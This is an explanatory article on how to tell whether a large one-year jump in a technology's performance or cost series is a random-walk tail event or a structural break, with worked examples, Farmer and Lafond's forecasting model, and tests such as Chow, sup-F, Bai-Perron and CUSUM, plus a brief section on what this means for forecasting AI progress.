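# Large jumps in technology progress data: random-walk tail events or structural breaks

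## What a jump in a performance series can mean

A performance series tracks how well or how cheaply a technology does its job over time. Examples include the light a lamp gives per watt, the price of a solar panel, and a computer program's score on a fixed set of problems. Most series improve unevenly, and occasionally one year's improvement is far larger than any before it.

A step like that may be a tail event, an unusually large shock from the same distribution as the shocks that made the earlier years uneven. Or it may be part of a structural break, a lasting change in how fast the technology improves or in how erratic its progress is. The old record remains a good guide to later years only if the step was a tail event.

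### Log scale, drift and volatility

Technologies tend to improve by percentages rather than by fixed amounts. If performance starts at 100 and grows by 22% a year, the first year adds 22 points and the twentieth adds nearly 1,000. On an ordinary chart, growth seems to speed up sharply in the late years, although the percentage rate never changed. Analysts therefore take the natural logarithm of performance, which turns steady percentage growth into a straight line and makes early and late fluctuations comparable. *Notes on the random walk model* (Nau, 2014) shows this with the monthly S&P 500 share index from 1950 to 2009. The monthly changes in index points get larger towards the end, while the changes in the logarithm keep roughly the same spread throughout.

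The yearly gain is the change in the natural logarithm of performance from one year to the next. A small gain nearly equals the percentage change (a gain of 0.05 is a rise of 5.1%), but the difference grows with the size of the gain, and a gain of 0.80 is a rise of 123%. For costs, the gain is the decrease in the logarithm, so halving the cost counts as a gain of 0.69, the same as doubling the performance.

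Drift is the average yearly gain, and volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly gains. Since the gains add up to the total change in the logarithm, the drift is that total divided by the number of years. Nau warns that this estimate is very sensitive to how much history the analyst includes.

A hypothetical technology has 20 yearly gains in log performance on record, with a mean of 0.20 (growth of about 22% a year) and a standard deviation of 0.15. These values are realistic. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) fitted a line relating volatility to drift in cost data for 53 technologies, and on that line a drift of 0.20 corresponds to a volatility of about 0.17. In year 21 the gain is 0.80, which is (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.15 = 4 standard deviations above the mean. Performance multiplies by 2.2 that year, compared with 1.2 in a typical year. The extra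 0.60 equals three years of typical progress.

The benchmark uses only the 20 years before the jump. Including the jump in the sample makes the average 0.23 and the standard deviation 0.20, which puts the jump less than 3 standard deviations from the average.

### One shock in two models

How much a jump matters later depends on what happens to a shock after the year in which it arrives. Write y(t) for the logarithm of performance in year t and μ for the drift. A random walk with drift is

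y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + shock(t)

so each year starts from wherever the last one ended. A trend with noise is

y(t) = y(0) + μt + shock(t)

so each year starts from a fixed line, and last year's shock has no bearing on it. Statistical software often uses other names: MathWorks' *trend stationary vs difference stationary* covers the trend with noise under "trend stationary" and the random walk under "difference stationary".

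Suppose log performance stands at 4.00 in year 20, a shock of 0.60 arrives in year 21, and no further shocks follow.

| Year | Random walk with drift: level (gain) | Trend with noise: level (gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 21 | 4.80 (0.80) | 4.80 (0.80) |
| 22 | 5.00 (0.20) | 4.40 (−0.40) |
| 23 | 5.20 (0.20) | 4.60 (0.20) |
| 24 | 5.40 (0.20) | 4.80 (0.20) |

In the random walk, the technology keeps the extra 0.60 permanently and continues to improve at its old pace from the higher level. In the trend with noise, it loses the whole 0.60 within a year, so performance falls by about a third and doesn't return to its year 21 level until year 24.

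The models also differ in how uncertain their forecasts are. Shocks accumulate in a random walk, so the typical forecast error grows with the square root of the horizon, even if the drift is known exactly. An error of 0.15 one year ahead becomes 0.30 four years ahead. Around a fixed trend, the typical error stays the same size. A good fit to past data does not show which model is right. *Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a section of a forecasting textbook, fits both kinds of trend to the yearly number of visitors to Australia from 1980 to 2010. Both fits give growth of 0.17 million visitors a year, but the forecast range is much wider when shocks are permanent.

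Real technologies can show both behaviours at once. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) splits the cost of solar power into the panels, which trade on a world market, and the rest of the installation, such as other equipment and permits. Panel costs have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990, and their forecast errors come from a random-walk model. If a country's installation costs are above the world average, they drift back towards it. About 85% of the logarithmic gap remains after each year, so a gap of 0.20 shrinks to about 0.09 in five years. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that countries learn from one another. Because reversion can be this slow, a temporary shock may look permanent for several years.

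The random walk is the better default for technology costs in general, because it gave more accurate forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's tests, especially over short horizons.

### Four readings of the jump

Tsay (1988), in *Outliers, level shifts, and variance changes in time series*, called such disturbances commonplace and complained that analysts often ignore them. The jump in year 21 could be read in four ways.

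The jump may be a measurement error. Someone may have tested an unrepresentative unit, changed the test conditions or copied a number wrongly, while the technology made only ordinary progress. The next sound measurement then reverses the jump, which produces the same pattern as a shock in a trend with noise. But a frontier series records only the best result so far, so it can never fall. Unless somebody removes the false record, the series stays flat at 4.80 until real performance catches up in year 24, and the error looks like three years of stagnation.

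A tail event permanently raises the level of the series but doesn't change its drift. The technology really is 2.2 times better than a year earlier, but the best guess for the next gain is still 0.20.

A drift break changes the average gain, so the line on a log chart becomes steeper. For example, if the drift has risen to 0.50, the gain of 0.80 contains a shock of only 0.30, or 2 standard deviations. At that drift, performance doubles about every 1.4 years instead of every 3.5.

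In a volatility break, the average gain stays at 0.20 but the shocks become larger. With a volatility of 0.40, the jump is an unremarkable 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Later years will include more jumps of this size, as well as results equally far below the mean.

| Reading | True level in year 21 | Drift afterwards | Volatility afterwards | Expected recorded gain in year 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
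| Measurement error | 4.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.40 |
| Tail event | 4.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Drift break (to 0.50) | 4.80 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Volatility break (to 0.40) | 4.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

One event can also raise both the level and the slope. In year 21 itself, nobody can tell from the series alone which reading is right, because the recorded number is 4.80 under all of them. Formal methods have the same limitation. According to IMSL's *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting*, a software manual, the procedure Chen and Liu published in 1993 for sorting outliers into types cannot classify an outlier that is the last observation in the series.

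These labels describe how the series behaves and leave the cause open. A shock is "random" here if it could not have been predicted from the earlier numbers, even if it has a good explanation. Nau notes that the peaks and valleys in exchange rates all had reasons in hindsight, but that a simple statistical model could not have used those reasons in advance. So a real invention can be a tail event. If a new material doubles a device's performance once and engineers then go back to improving the device at the usual rate, the drift has not changed, even though the invention was important.

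The drift of a series can also change without any invention. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, while the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. As turbines become a smaller share of the total cost, the total falls more slowly, even though neither part has changed its own rate. An analyst who finds a break in such a series will not find an event that caused it.

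### What the reading changes for AI

People base their expectations of sudden AI progress partly on jumps like these. Some researchers count large discontinuities in past technologies to estimate how often AI might make a similar jump, and observers use a year of surprising AI test results to predict the next few years. Which years those results are evidence about depends on whether observers interpret the jump as a random-walk tail event or a structural break.

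In the running example, a tail event brings a milestone due in year 30 at the old pace forward to year 27, and every later milestone also arrives three years early. With a drift break to 0.50, the time saved keeps growing. The milestone due in year 30 arrives during year 24, more than six years early, and the one due in year 40 arrives during year 28, more than twelve years early. Anyone preparing safeguards for a dangerous capability loses three years after a tail event, but most of the available time after a drift break. A volatility break leaves the central dates much closer to the tail-event case, but makes them all less certain and raises the chance of another abrupt year.

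*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues for wide uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive, because technology is hard to forecast. Researchers who study technology trends have begun to address this problem directly. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Which technologies will shape our future?* (2026), the Oxford Martin Programme on Forecasting Technological Change studies, among other things, how AI capabilities improve and which technologies might develop so fast that they endanger humanity.

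### P-values, likelihoods and information criteria

Arguments over which reading is right use three statistical tools.

A p-value is the probability, under a specified model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, American Statistical Association, 2016) stresses that a p-value is not the probability that chance alone produced the data. If the shocks follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and the drift and volatility are exactly 0.20 and 0.15, a gain of 0.80 or more has a p-value of about 1 in 32,000.

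Such a number casts doubt on the whole model, and the wrong assumption may be the normal distribution rather than the constant drift. In October 1987 the logarithm of the S&P 500 fell by 0.245, a drop of about 22% in the index itself. That was more than 5 standard deviations, in a record of only 714 months. Nau puts the odds of a deviation that large at about 1 in 1.7 million under a normal distribution. Stock prices have more extreme months than a normal distribution predicts, and a technology may have more extreme years.

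A likelihood measures how probable the observed data are under a model with particular parameter values. A gain of 0.80 is about 400 times more likely with a drift of 0.50 than with the old drift of 0.20, and about 360 times more likely if the drift stays at 0.20 and the volatility rises to 0.40. The jump by itself therefore favours either kind of break over no change, but hardly distinguishes a drift break from a volatility break. The comparison with no change is unfair, because both alternatives use values picked after the jump to make it look normal.

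An information criterion corrects for some of that unfairness by charging a model for every parameter it estimates. With L for the highest likelihood the model can reach, K for the number of parameters and n for the number of observations, the two common versions are

AIC = −2 ln L + 2K

BIC = −2 ln L + K ln n

and the lower score is better. Only differences between scores carry meaning. As a rule of thumb for AIC, Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, give a model within 2 points of the best one substantial support, a model 4 to 7 points behind considerably less, and a model more than 10 points behind essentially none. For short records they recommend a corrected version, AICc, which adds 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1) to the penalty.

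Comparing models by AIC also requires that they describe the same data. A random walk describes yearly changes and a trend with noise describes levels, so the difference between their AICs does not show which model is better.

For the 21 gains of the running example, a model with a separate drift for year 21 fits about 12 points better than a model with one drift throughout. After the penalty for the extra parameter, the advantage is about 10 points on AIC and about 9 on AICc or BIC. But a drift that applies to a single year is equivalent to a single outsized shock, so even a margin this large can't distinguish a drift break from a one-off shock. The model would also score exactly the same if the gain of 0.80 were a typing error.

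## How large a jump steady random progress can produce

Before an analyst attributes the gain of 0.80 in year 21 to a structural break, it helps to know how often a technology with constant drift and volatility gains that much in a year. The answer depends on the noise model, and Farmer and Lafond's is a good starting point because they tested it on thousands of forecasts.

### A random walk for costs

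The model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. A shock added to the logarithm multiplies the cost, which is why the model is called a "geometric random walk". The shocks are independent and normally distributed. Each technology has its own drift μ and volatility K, both constant over time, but all technologies otherwise follow the same process.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly gains and extend the series at that rate from its latest value. The forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive during the τ years, and their variances add up to K²τ. The average of m gains also misses the true drift by a random amount with variance K²/m, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year, which adds K²τ²/m. The total variance of the error is

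K²A, where A = τ + τ²/m

In the running example, with 20 recorded gains and a volatility of 0.15, the typical forecast error four years ahead is 0.33, compared with 0.30 if the drift were known exactly. Twenty years ahead, it is 0.95, compared with 0.67.

The analyst must estimate the volatility from the same m gains. If the forecast error is divided by the estimated volatility and by √A, the result follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution, and the tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom fall. The mean squared error, in units of the estimated variance, becomes

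(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

With m = 5, uncertainty about the volatility alone doubles the variance of the scaled forecast errors. These errors have the same distribution for every technology and horizon, so Farmer and Lafond could pool errors from milk and transistors in a single test.

### Forecasting the past

Most of the data came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve DataBase, a collection of whatever cost series its compilers could find. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs fell at a statistically significant rate. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals, and the rest include hard disks, solar panels, cars and Japanese beer. The filter used each technology's complete record, including the years later used to test the model's forecasts, so the test excludes nuclear power, whose costs rose, and a dozen other technologies without clear improvement.

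The measure is the cost of one unit. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), who worked with similar data, warned that the nature of a unit can change over time. A transistor in a modern chip, for example, may perform quite differently from an earlier standalone transistor, so some apparent shocks are changes in the product.

Rates of progress vary so much between technologies that the size of a jump should be judged against the drift and volatility of its own series. A gain of 0.80 would have been slightly below average for DNA sequencing, which had a drift of 0.84 and a volatility of 0.83. The same gain would have been a little over 1 standard deviation above the mean for transistors (drift 0.50, volatility 0.24) and 4.7 standard deviations above it for solar panels (drift 0.10, volatility 0.15).

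Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting. For each technology and each year, they fitted the model to the five most recent gains and forecast every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. Five gains is a very short window, but it allowed 6,391 forecasts. Because these forecasts overlap heavily, their errors are not independent and ordinary significance tests don't apply. Farmer and Lafond instead simulated many copies of the dataset in which the model was true, ran the same forecasts on each copy, and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

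The errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce.

### Shocks that last into the next year

Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over:

gain(t) = μ + v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

Here v(t) is the new shock in year t, and θ is the share of it that returns a year later. If θ is positive, a good year tends to be followed by another, and the errors at long horizons are larger. The individual records were too short to estimate θ reliably, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all technologies.

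There were two candidate values. A weighted average of the estimates from individual technologies gave 0.25, while matching the size of the forecast errors required 0.63. With 0.63, between 16% and 21% of the simulated datasets (depending on the measure of mismatch) fitted the predicted distribution worse than the real data did, so the real mismatch was unremarkable. With 0.25, the share was about 1% or less, and independent shocks did even worse. Progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be somewhat slower than forecast.

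The good fit at 0.63 is partly built in, because Farmer and Lafond chose that value to match the size of these same errors. Still, a single value might not have fit all 20 horizons.

Some of the correlation may come from how the yearly figures are calculated. Many are averages over the year, and Farmer and Lafond note that averaging a random walk creates correlation by itself. A price cut in July lowers prices for half of that year and all of the next, so a single shock makes the yearly average fall two years in a row. For a random walk with independent shocks, averaging produces a θ of about 0.27, which is close to the lower estimate but too small to account for the estimate of 0.63.

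Carry-over barely changes the probability of a jump one year ahead, but it does change the gains expected after a jump. If year 20 brought no shock and θ is 0.63, the shock of 0.60 in year 21 adds another 0.38 in year 22. The expected gain is then 0.58 in year 22 and doesn't return to 0.20 until year 23, so a second fast year is weak evidence of a break.

### What constant parameters leave out

The model contains no structural breaks. Farmer and Lafond say their data include several clear ones, but argue that breaks are not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. The measured errors already include any that the breaks caused.

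The model's close match to the forecast errors is reassuring for a forecaster, but less so for someone trying to separate shocks from breaks, because the errors contain both. A high θ and a change in drift partway through a forecast both make long-range errors larger. The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 may therefore partly reflect real breaks, although Farmer and Lafond point to the poor estimates that such short records give.

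Evidence suggests that most drifts were fairly stable. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window of past data from 4 to 16 years, forecast errors shrank about as much as they should if old gains still help predict later ones. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data for longer windows.

A single drift can still describe a technology poorly. Farmer and Lafond give computer memory (DRAM) a drift of 0.45 over its whole record, while *Measuring Moore's Law* reports that the decline in memory chip prices later slowed. Studies of computing over longer periods have found faster-than-exponential improvement. Farmer and Lafond accept that their version of Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

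Better data might explain some of the shocks. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. Besides the models of performance over time, it covers experience curves, which relate cost to how much producers have made so far, and diffusion curves, which describe how a technology spreads.

Production data would probably not make the jump in year 21 much less puzzling, even though a sudden expansion of production might account for a sudden fall in cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) found that experience curves, which predict cost from production, forecast only slightly better than the random walk. The two methods' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so when one method forecasts a year badly, the other usually will too.

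Diffusion research has since produced forecasts with wide, tested error ranges. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), the upper end of the 90% range for solar power in 2050 is about 16 times the lower end.

### The odds for year 21

The earlier figure of 1 in 32,000, or about 0.003% a year, assumes that shocks are normal and that the drift and volatility are known exactly. But the drift of 0.20 and volatility of 0.15 are estimates from 20 gains. The true volatility could well be 0.18 or 0.20, which would make the jump much less extreme.

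Farmer and Lafond's formula accounts for the uncertainty in the estimated drift and volatility. For a forecast one year ahead from 20 gains, A is 1 + 1/20 = 1.05. The jump of 4 estimated standard deviations becomes 4/√1.05 = 3.90, and a Student t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom exceeds that value with probability 0.05%, or about 1 in 2,100. Nearly all of the increase in probability comes from the uncertain volatility. If only the drift were uncertain, the odds would be about 1 in 21,000.

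Shorter records make the jump less surprising. The same jump of 4 standard deviations has a probability of about 0.2% if the benchmark comes from ten gains, and about 1.1% if it comes from five.

The shocks themselves may also have heavier tails than a normal distribution. A common choice is a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance. If the drift and volatility are known, the jump then has a 0.3% probability each year, roughly 100 times its probability under a normal distribution.

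| Gain | Distance above the drift | Normal shocks, parameters known | Normal shocks, parameters estimated from 20 gains | Student t shocks (3 degrees of freedom), parameters known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.65 | 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.80 | 4 standard deviations | 0.003% | 0.05% | 0.3% |

With heavy-tailed shocks and estimated parameters together, the probability would be higher still.

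The normal and Student t distributions give almost the same probability at 2 standard deviations, so 20 ordinary years of data on one technology provide almost no evidence about which one applies. Telling them apart requires pooling data from many technologies.

Farmer and Lafond found little sign of heavy tails in their pooled errors. In their simulations, Student t shocks increased forecast errors mainly at short horizons, whereas the real errors were too large at every horizon. Heavy tails are therefore a poor explanation for the overall mismatch, but they could still be present. Even with θ at 0.63, the real errors one and two years ahead were visibly larger than the model predicted (though within its error bars), and heavy tails would show up at these short horizons. Estimating volatility from only five gains also makes the scaled errors heavy-tailed even when the shocks are normal,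 which could make a moderately heavy tail in the shocks hard to detect.

If the analyst chose this one series in advance, a jump of this size would be unusual under either tail. Even with the heavier tail, its probability is 0.3% a year, or about 6% over 20 years.

### Fifty series instead of one

Analysts usually look at more than one series. A collection of 50 technologies with 20 yearly gains each has 1,000 chances for a jump. If no series has a structural break, the expected number of gains at least 4 standard deviations above the drift is 1,000 times the probability of such a gain in a single year.

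With known parameters and normal shocks, the expected number is about 0.03. It rises to about 0.5 if the analyst estimates every benchmark from the 20 gains before it. With the heavier tail and known parameters, the expected number is about 3.

So in a collection of this size, the tail can decide the verdict. If the shocks are normal and independent, the chance of at least one such jump is only 3%, and finding one would be good evidence that something changed. With the heavier tail the chance is 95%, and a collection without a single jump would be the surprise. (The shape of the tail also affects the probabilities that regime-switching models assign to their states, a separate problem.)

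Some shocks affect many technologies at once. A fall in the price of oil, for instance, can make many chemicals cheaper in the same year. Shared shocks don't change the expected number of jumps, but they bunch the jumps together, so more collections of technologies have none and a few have many.

### Series picked because they jumped

An ordinary p-value assumes that the analyst chose the series and the year before seeing the result. If the analyst instead searches the collection and reports the largest gain, the p-value overstates the evidence for a break. Among 1,000 independent normal gains, the largest is typically 3.2 standard deviations above the drift. The ordinary p-value for a gain of that size is about 0.07%, but half of all such collections contain one at least that large without any break.

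With the heavier tail, the largest gain is typically 6.7 standard deviations above the drift. An analyst who assumed normal shocks would put the odds against a gain that large at about 100 billion to 1.

A simple correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of gains searched. In the running example, with known parameters and normal shocks, this raises it from 1 in 32,000 to about 3%. But the number of gains searched is often unknown, because people write about technologies that leapt ahead and ignore the steady ones. If 500 technologies could have attracted the same interest, each with 20 gains on record, the chance of at least one jump that large is about 27% even with normal shocks.

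Selection also exaggerates how large a jump is compared with the years around it. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) followed the best values of 29 hand-picked capabilities of electronic components, using about 1.74 million product records. It counted a year as an advance if the frontier rose by more than about 26%. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79.3% of the total gain on average. Progress in these components does look uneven, but selection inflates that share because the first year of each window was chosen for its large gain, while the other two could have gains of any size. In the running example, the first year would supply 0.80 of a total of 1.20, or 67%, even though the next two years are normal.

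M'Hamdi and Jeong also found that 77.8% of runs of consecutive advances lasted only one year. Independent yearly draws with a 22% chance of an advance would give the same figure, so this result doesn't show that progress alternates between fast and slow periods.

One remedy is to fix the list of technologies before looking at their gains, then count every jump among them and compare the total with the 0.03 or 3 expected without breaks. This requires complete records even for technologies that had no jumps.

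If the analyst has only the one series that attracted attention, the useful evidence for a drift break is the gains after the jump, because nobody selected the series for those. Including the jump would bias the estimate of the new drift. With gains of 0.80, 0.20 and 0.20 in years 21 to 23, the three-year average is 0.40, twice the old drift, even though the drift never changed. If shocks carry over, the gain in year 22 may also contain part of the year 21 shock. In Farmer and Lafond's correlated model, year 23 is the first year whose gain is independent of the jump, so a test that avoids this bias has to start there.

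## Testing whether the rate of improvement has changed

A drift break is a change in the average yearly gain. Tests for one compare earlier gains with later ones, and they differ mainly in how the analyst chooses the dividing date. They use gains because, even when the drift is constant, straight lines fitted to the levels of a random walk often seem to break.

### A date fixed in advance

Suppose a record has n gains before the possible break and m gains after it. With d for the difference between the two averages and s for the volatility, the test statistic is

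t = d / (s × √(1/n + 1/m))

The denominator is the typical difference that chance would produce if the drift had never changed.

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, makes the same comparison with squared deviations. The analyst adds up the squared deviations from a single average for the whole record (SSE₁), then does the same with a separate average for each period (SSE₂). The statistic is

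F = (SSE₁ − SSE₂) / (SSE₂ / (n + m − 2))

and it equals t² if s comes from the deviations around the two averages. Hansen (1992) describes an equivalent method that works in any regression program. The analyst adds a dummy variable, which is 0 before the date and 1 from then on, and tests whether its coefficient differs from zero.

If the shocks are independent and normal with constant volatility, a record of 20 to 30 gains with no change in drift gives a t above about 2.1 or below about −2.1 only 5% of the time. For the jump in year 21 alone, t is 0.60 / (0.15 × √1.05) = 3.90, the same distance as in the forecast calculation. When the later period contains only one gain, testing for a change in drift is the same as testing whether that gain is an outlier.

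A real change in drift without a jump takes longer to detect. Suppose the drift doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 after 20 years, while the volatility stays at 0.15. The expected t is 1.3 after one year, 2.2 after three and 2.7 after five, so it passes the threshold after about three years. The chance of detection is then only about 50%, because half of all records will have a t below the expected value. It takes a little over six years to reach an 80% chance.

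These figures apply only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the gains. This rules out dates picked from a chart, and also some historical dates that seem independent of the data. Hansen's example is the oil shock of 1974. Economists associate it with a slowdown because output slowed afterwards, so the choice of 1974 depends on the data. Even when the date is properly chosen, a significant result may reflect a change at some other time, as Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*. If the drift had doubled in year 16, a test at year 21 would still tend to find higher gains afterwards.

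### Searching for the date

In 1960 the economist Richard Quandt proposed calculating the statistic at every possible break date and keeping the largest value. This is called the sup-F test or the Quandt likelihood ratio test. Researchers rarely used it for three decades because nobody knew how large the maximum would be in a stable series. Standard theory doesn't cover the case, since the date of a break has no meaning if there was no break. Andrews (1993) worked out the distribution of the maximum for long records in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*.

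Searching for the break date raises the critical value because each extra date tested is another chance for noise to produce a large difference. The values below, from the corrected tables in Andrews (2003), show how fast it rises. They are for one parameter at the 5% level, and their square roots are comparable with t.

| Dates searched | Critical value | Equivalent t |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 3.79 | 1.95 |
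| Middle 20% of the record | 6.40 | 2.53 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 2.95 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 3.12 |

An analyst who searched the middle 70% of a long record for a break but kept the ordinary threshold of 1.96 would find a false break in about a third of stable series. The same caution applies to any breakpoint placed where it best fits the data, such as the one the research group Epoch AI fitted to AI capability scores.

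Most applications don't search for a break in the first and last 15% of the record, because an average of very few gains is unreliable. In the example, the true break date falls in the excluded part until four years after the break. The expected t is 2.86 after six years and 3.04 after seven, so it takes about seven years to pass 2.95. If the test searched the middle 90% of the record instead, the expected t would take eight years to pass the critical value.

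| Years since the drift doubled | Expected t | Chance of detection, date fixed in advance | Chance of detection, date searched for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 23% | date excluded |
| 3 | 2.2 | 54% | date excluded |
| 5 | 2.7 | 72% | about 40% |
| 7 | 3.0 | 83% | about 54% |
| 10 | 3.4 | 91% | about 69% |

The last column counts only the statistic at the true date, so it slightly understates the chance of finding some break.

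Collecting more later data can't make up for a short early record, because the term 1/n stays in the formula however large m becomes. With 20 early gains, the expected t for a rise of 0.10 never exceeds 2.98. A search is therefore unlikely to detect a rise in drift much smaller than 0.10, even though 0.10 is half the old drift.

The delays are also longer if shocks carry over into the next year. With Farmer and Lafond's higher estimate of the carry-over, 0.63, the averages vary more than the formula assumes, and an uncorrected 5% test on a long record would falsely detect a change roughly 15% of the time. Correcting for this lengthens the three-year delay to about six years and the seven-year delay to about 16 years, which may be longer than a technology's entire record.

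Andrews's critical values can also be too low for short records. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested seven parameters of a forecasting model for US output on about 50 years of quarterly data. The p-value was 0.008 from the long-record theory but 0.106 from a bootstrap. A bootstrap generates many artificial records without a break, using deviations like those in the real data, and repeats the whole search on each one. The p-value is the share of artificial records whose maximum is at least as large as the real record's. Boldea and Hall recommend always obtaining critical values this way.

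A test of the average gain alone is less prone to this problem. In *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, van Norden (2010) simulated data without breaks and found that the tests still detected breaks too often, especially when they searched near the ends of the record. The excess came mostly from tests of the parameter that links each month's growth to the previous month's, while tests of the constant were generally accurate.

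### A dummy for the jump year

The gain of 0.80 in year 21 complicates all these tests. Suppose it is a tail event and every later gain is 0.20. Counting year 21 as the first year of the later period then inflates that period's average gain, and therefore t.

| Last year on record | Average gain since year 21 | t with the jump in the later period | t with a dummy for year 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.80 | 3.9 | none |
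| 22 | 0.50 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 23 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.32 | 1.4 | 0 |

In year 22 the increase in drift is still significant at the 5% level, although the only new gain was ordinary. By year 23 it is no longer significant, partly because the jump has also inflated the estimate of volatility. If the analyst keeps the old volatility of 0.15, t is 2.2, the same value that a real doubling of the drift would produce on average after three years.

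Moving the jump into the earlier period instead makes a real break harder to detect, because it raises both the old average and the estimated volatility. If the drift does rise to 0.40 from year 22, the expected t-statistic after three years is only about 1.4.

The remedy is to give the jump year a dummy variable of its own:

gain(t) = a + b × jump(t) + d × later(t) + shock(t)

Here jump(t) is 1 in year 21 and 0 in every other year, and later(t) is 1 from year 22 on. The coefficient a is the old drift, b is the extra gain in year 21, and d is the change in drift. Because b is chosen to fit year 21 exactly, that year no longer affects the estimate of d or s. In the example, b is 0.60 and d is zero.

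The dummy removes one year of evidence, so a drift that doubled in year 21 would pass the fixed-date threshold in year 24 instead of year 23. In return, the analyst can use a threshold t of about 2.1 instead of 2.95 if they commit, as soon as the jump appears, to testing the gains from year 22 onwards, because the date is then fixed in advance. An analyst who picks the same date in year 30, after noticing that later gains look high, has searched for the date and needs the higher threshold.

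If shocks carry over, year 22 needs a dummy as well. But adding a dummy for every inconvenient year will shrink the estimated volatility and can make almost any difference look significant, so the analyst should set the rule for adding dummies before running the test.

### More than one break

A technology may speed up for a decade and then return to its old pace. Suppose the drift is 0.20 for ten years, 0.40 for the next ten and 0.20 for another ten. The best single split compares one slow decade with the fast decade and the other slow decade combined, and its expected t is only 1.7. Comparing the middle decade with the other two gives 3.4, but searching over two dates also requires a higher threshold.

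In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding several breaks. It divides the record at the dates that give the smallest total of squared deviations. With thirty yearly gains, there are 118,755 ways to place five breaks but only 465 different stretches of consecutive years, so an algorithm can calculate the squared deviations for each stretch once and then find the best combination.

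Analysts choose the number of breaks through a sequence of tests. They first test the hypothesis of no breaks against either a fixed number of breaks or any number up to a maximum, usually five. If they reject that hypothesis, they test for one more break within each of the periods found so far, and continue until they find no more. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, caution that this sequence sometimes stops too early, for instance when the third period resembles the first. They advise using the test against any number of breaks up to the maximum to decide whether there is a break at all, even if the test for a single break finds none.

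Each step could find a false break, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% level for each test when the maximum number of breaks is five. This raises the one-break threshold in Andrews's tables from 2.95 to 3.49, and the expected t for a doubled drift takes 11 years to reach it. Each period separated by breaks must also cover a minimum share of the record, usually 15%, which means at least five years in a 30-year series.

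Information criteria can also be used to choose the number of breaks, but the penalty must account for the search over break dates. Boldea and Hall describe a modified BIC that penalises each break date as heavily as three ordinary parameters. With 27 gains, one drift break then adds about 13 points to the penalty for the new average and its date. Seven years after the drift doubled, the better fit offsets only about 8 of those points, so the criterion would usually still select a constant drift.

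### Monitoring new gains

Anyone following a technology will want to repeat the test every year, but a 5% error rate applies to only one test, and each repetition raises the chance of a false alarm. Even if the old drift and volatility are known exactly, comparing the average gain since a fixed date with the old drift at the 5% level every year gives a 14% chance of a false alarm within five years and 19% within ten. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) point out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that endless retesting will signal a nonexistent break with probability one.

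One alternative is CUSUM (cumulative sum) monitoring. The analyst estimates the drift from a stable training period, adds up how far each new gain lies above or below it, and signals a break when the sum first crosses a boundary. The analyst sets the boundary far enough from zero to keep the chance of a false alarm low over the whole monitoring period.

For example, suppose monitoring starts in year 21 and lasts ten years, with a known drift of 0.20 and volatility of 0.15. If the series is stable, the sum has at most a 5% chance of rising above 6.2 standard deviations during those ten years. If the drift doubles, each year adds 1.33 standard deviations on average, and the expected sum passes 6.2 in the fifth year. Monitoring is therefore slower than a single test at the right date, but it doesn't require the analyst to know when the break will come.

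According to Hansen's 1992 article, the CUSUM test mainly detects changes in a model's constant term. This is a serious weakness when testing many economic models, but in a model of yearly gains the constant term is the drift, which is the rate of improvement being tested here.

A jump distorts this test more than it distorts the Chow test, because a sum never averages it away. The shock in year 21 adds 4 standard deviations, which leaves the sum only 2.2 short of the boundary. With the drift unchanged at 0.20, the chance of a false alarm over the remaining nine years is about 35%. The sum therefore has to exclude the jump year, just as the regression needs a dummy for it.

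CUSUM monitoring can also be slow to detect a late break, because the years before the break contribute only noise to the sum. *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change* (2020) proposes summing backwards from the latest observation, which makes recent changes much easier to detect. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection* (2024) describes the Page-CUSUM, which compares the training average with the average over a recent window, using the window that makes the difference largest.

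### Breaks in the last few years of a record

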